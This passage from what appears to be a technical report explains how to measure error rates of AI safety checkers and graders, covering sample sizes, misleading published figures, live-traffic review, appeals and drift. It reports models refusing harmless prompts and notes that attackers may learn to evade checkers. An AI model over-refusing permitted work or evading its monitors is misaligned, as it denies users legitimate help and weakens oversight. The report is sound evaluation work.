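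Llama-3.1-8B still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of that second set, because most of the responses were obvious refusals. The smaller graders tended to mistake harmful answers for evasions when they were written as fiction or history. An operator who checked only overall agreement would miss this error, but would see it by counting how often the grader used each label.

A grader's mistakes also limit how low an error rate it can measure. If t is the true over-refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the grader recognizes, and f the share of helpful answers that it wrongly calls refusals, then

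measured rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

With t = 0.5%, s = 95% and f = 2%, the measured rate is about 2.5%, five times the true rate. An operator can estimate s and f by having two people label a sample of responses without seeing the grader's labels. When refusals are rare, having people check every response that the grader flags as a refusal is simpler.

### How many cases a test needs

Meng and Zhang's short word list blocked 1 of 30 safe prompts, or 3.3%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. If the true rate were at the upper end, the list would block at most one prompt in only 2.5% of such tests. An operator can't tell from this result whether the list rarely blocks safe prompts or blocks them too often to be useful.

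A small test is weak evidence of a low false block rate, even if the checker makes no false blocks. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false blocks in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below p with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough cases to make that probability 5% or less, which is roughly 3 ÷ p cases. For p = 0.1%, the exact number is 2,995. The operator needs more cases if the checker makes any false blocks during the test.

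| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The same numbers apply to missed violations. To show that its checker catches at least 98% of false refund promises, the airline needs to test it on 149 such promises and find no misses. XSTest's 250 safe prompts can't show that a checker's false block rate is below about 1.2%, even if the checker passes them all.

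A good checker can also fail a test by chance, though a larger test makes this less likely. A checker whose actual false block rate is 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a false block. With 20,000 cases, the operator can allow up to 12 false blocks, and the same checker passes about 79% of the time.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the traffic in question. Rewording 100 prompts 30 times each does not produce 3,000 independent cases. Repeating a prompt still helps find unstable verdicts. Jordan took the non-harmful prompts that each model had refused and gave them to that model four more times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a mixture of refusals and answers on 105 of 774 prompts, and GPT-5.6 did so on 9 of 568.

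### How published figures can mislead

- **The best setting for each test.** Qwen3Guard's average of 90.0 combines the better mode's score from each set of prompts. The developers of *YuFeng-XGuard* list the two modes separately, which is fairer because an operator has to choose one before seeing the traffic.
- **Measures that reward rejection.** ARc's soundness measure is one of these. In *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), Red Hat gives the example of a one-line program that blocks everything and scores 100% on any test made up only of attacks.
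- **Altered answers.** Most of the wrong answers in ARc's main test were artificial. *RefusalBench* (2025), unrelated to the biology test, alters answerable questions until a model should decline them. An expert checked 180 alterations from each of its two test sets. Such a check can confirm that the labels are right, but real mistakes may still be harder to spot than artificial ones.
- **Developers testing their own products.** Amazon both sells ARc and tested it. Wang and Li report an average F1 of 88.5 for their own checker on four sets of responses, compared with 80.5 for Qwen3Guard's strict mode. One set accounts for about 6 points of the gap. On the other three, the lead is 2.3 points.
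- **F1 at an unrealistic base rate.** Red Hat's tutorial tests a small classifier on roughly equal numbers of attacks and safe prompts. It catches 82.3% of the attacks and blocks 2.3% of the safe prompts, for an F1 of 0.89. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of 3.5% and an F1 of 0.07.

### Reviewing live traffic

After release, false blocks are much easier to measure than missed violations. The invented checker in the report's first table blocks 10,940 of a million outputs. If reviewers label a random 200 of the blocked outputs, they will typically find that between 5% and 13% are real violations. That means the checker made between about 9,500 and 10,400 false blocks, a false block rate of 0.95% to 1.04%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

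Reviewers who put the same effort into the passed outputs find almost nothing. The checker missed 50 violations in 989,060 passed outputs, about 1 in 20,000, so reviewers would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they read 1,000 and found none, they still couldn't rule out almost 3,000 missed violations.

Reviewers can find more missed violations by concentrating on the passed outputs most likely to contain them, such as those that scored just below the threshold, drew a complaint or were flagged by a different checker. Suppose a second checker flags 20,000 of the passed outputs, and these include 40 of the 50 missed violations. A random sample of 1,000 flagged outputs would contain two violations on average, and multiplying by 20 gives the estimate of 40. Reviewers still need a small random sample of the rest, because both checkers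 may miss the same kind of violation. The operator can also periodically send known violations through the live system to test whether it still catches them.

Anthropic has published refusal rates for live traffic, such as 0.05% for its latest chemical-weapons classifiers. These rates don't measure how often the classifiers make mistakes, so an outsider judging them would also need the share of refusals that reviewers found to be wrong and an estimate of the violations that got through.

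### Appeals and rule changes

Appeals reveal false blocks that reviewers might not recognize, because the user can explain what the request was for. But they are a poor measure of the error rate, because many users leave without appealing. A rise in appeals might mean that false blocks have increased, or only that the appeal button has become easier to find. Recording the rule, threshold and software version behind each disputed decision helps a reviewer reproduce it.

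Someone must also be able to act on what the appeals reveal. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends naming people who have the information, time and authority to challenge decisions, change the policy or suspend use of the system. An operator can decide in advance what would trigger a suspension, such as a certain number of confirmed violations in a week.

Every rule change can break something that used to work, so each rule needs a permanent set of cases that it must block and similar ones that it must pass. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that reviews confidentiality agreements against a company's policy, uses altered agreements to test whether each rule can detect a violation. Harmless near-matches would test whether a rule flags acceptable text. Meng and Zhang turn each successful attack into a new rule or an adjusted threshold. Such an attack belongs in the permanent set,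 but the operator shouldn't use it to estimate the catch rate, because the new rule or threshold was chosen to stop it.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same cases makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless cases and the new one blocks 29. If these were two separate samples, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Now suppose both versions ran on the same cases, and the new one fixed 3 of the old false blocks and added 12. If a changed verdict were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Reading the 12 new false blocks will often show which rule caused them. The operator can also run the new version on live traffic without letting it block anything, and review the cases where the two versions disagree.

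### Signs of drift

A checker's error rates can change even if nobody edits its rules. Users bring new topics, attackers find new wording, and providers update their models. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's full study did not identify a particular version, so a later test under the same name might measure a different model. Röttger and colleagues got slightly different answers from GPT-4 to the same prompts at different times, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Running a fixed set of cases every week, and recording the model version where the provider gives one, can reveal such changes.

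The share of traffic that the checker blocks is the easiest warning sign to watch, but a rise can mean either more attacks or more false blocks. If blocks in the first table's traffic rise from 10,940 to 20,940 a month and all the extra blocks are attacks, about 52% of blocks will be correct. If the extra blocks are all false, only about 4.5% will be. Reviewing 100 blocked outputs is enough to tell these cases apart. If attacks have increased, the operator might need a stricter setting. If false blocks have increased, the traffic probably now includes a harmless topic that the checker's policy doesn't cover.

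A steady overall block rate can hide changes in opposite directions, so it helps to track blocks separately by language, subject and product. A sudden fall needs as much attention as a rise, because attackers may have learned to avoid the checker. Other warning signs are a growing share of successful appeals, more disagreement with a second checker, and scores that bunch closer to the threshold. After any of these, or after a change of model, the operator should label a fresh sample and measure both error rates again before changing the threshold.
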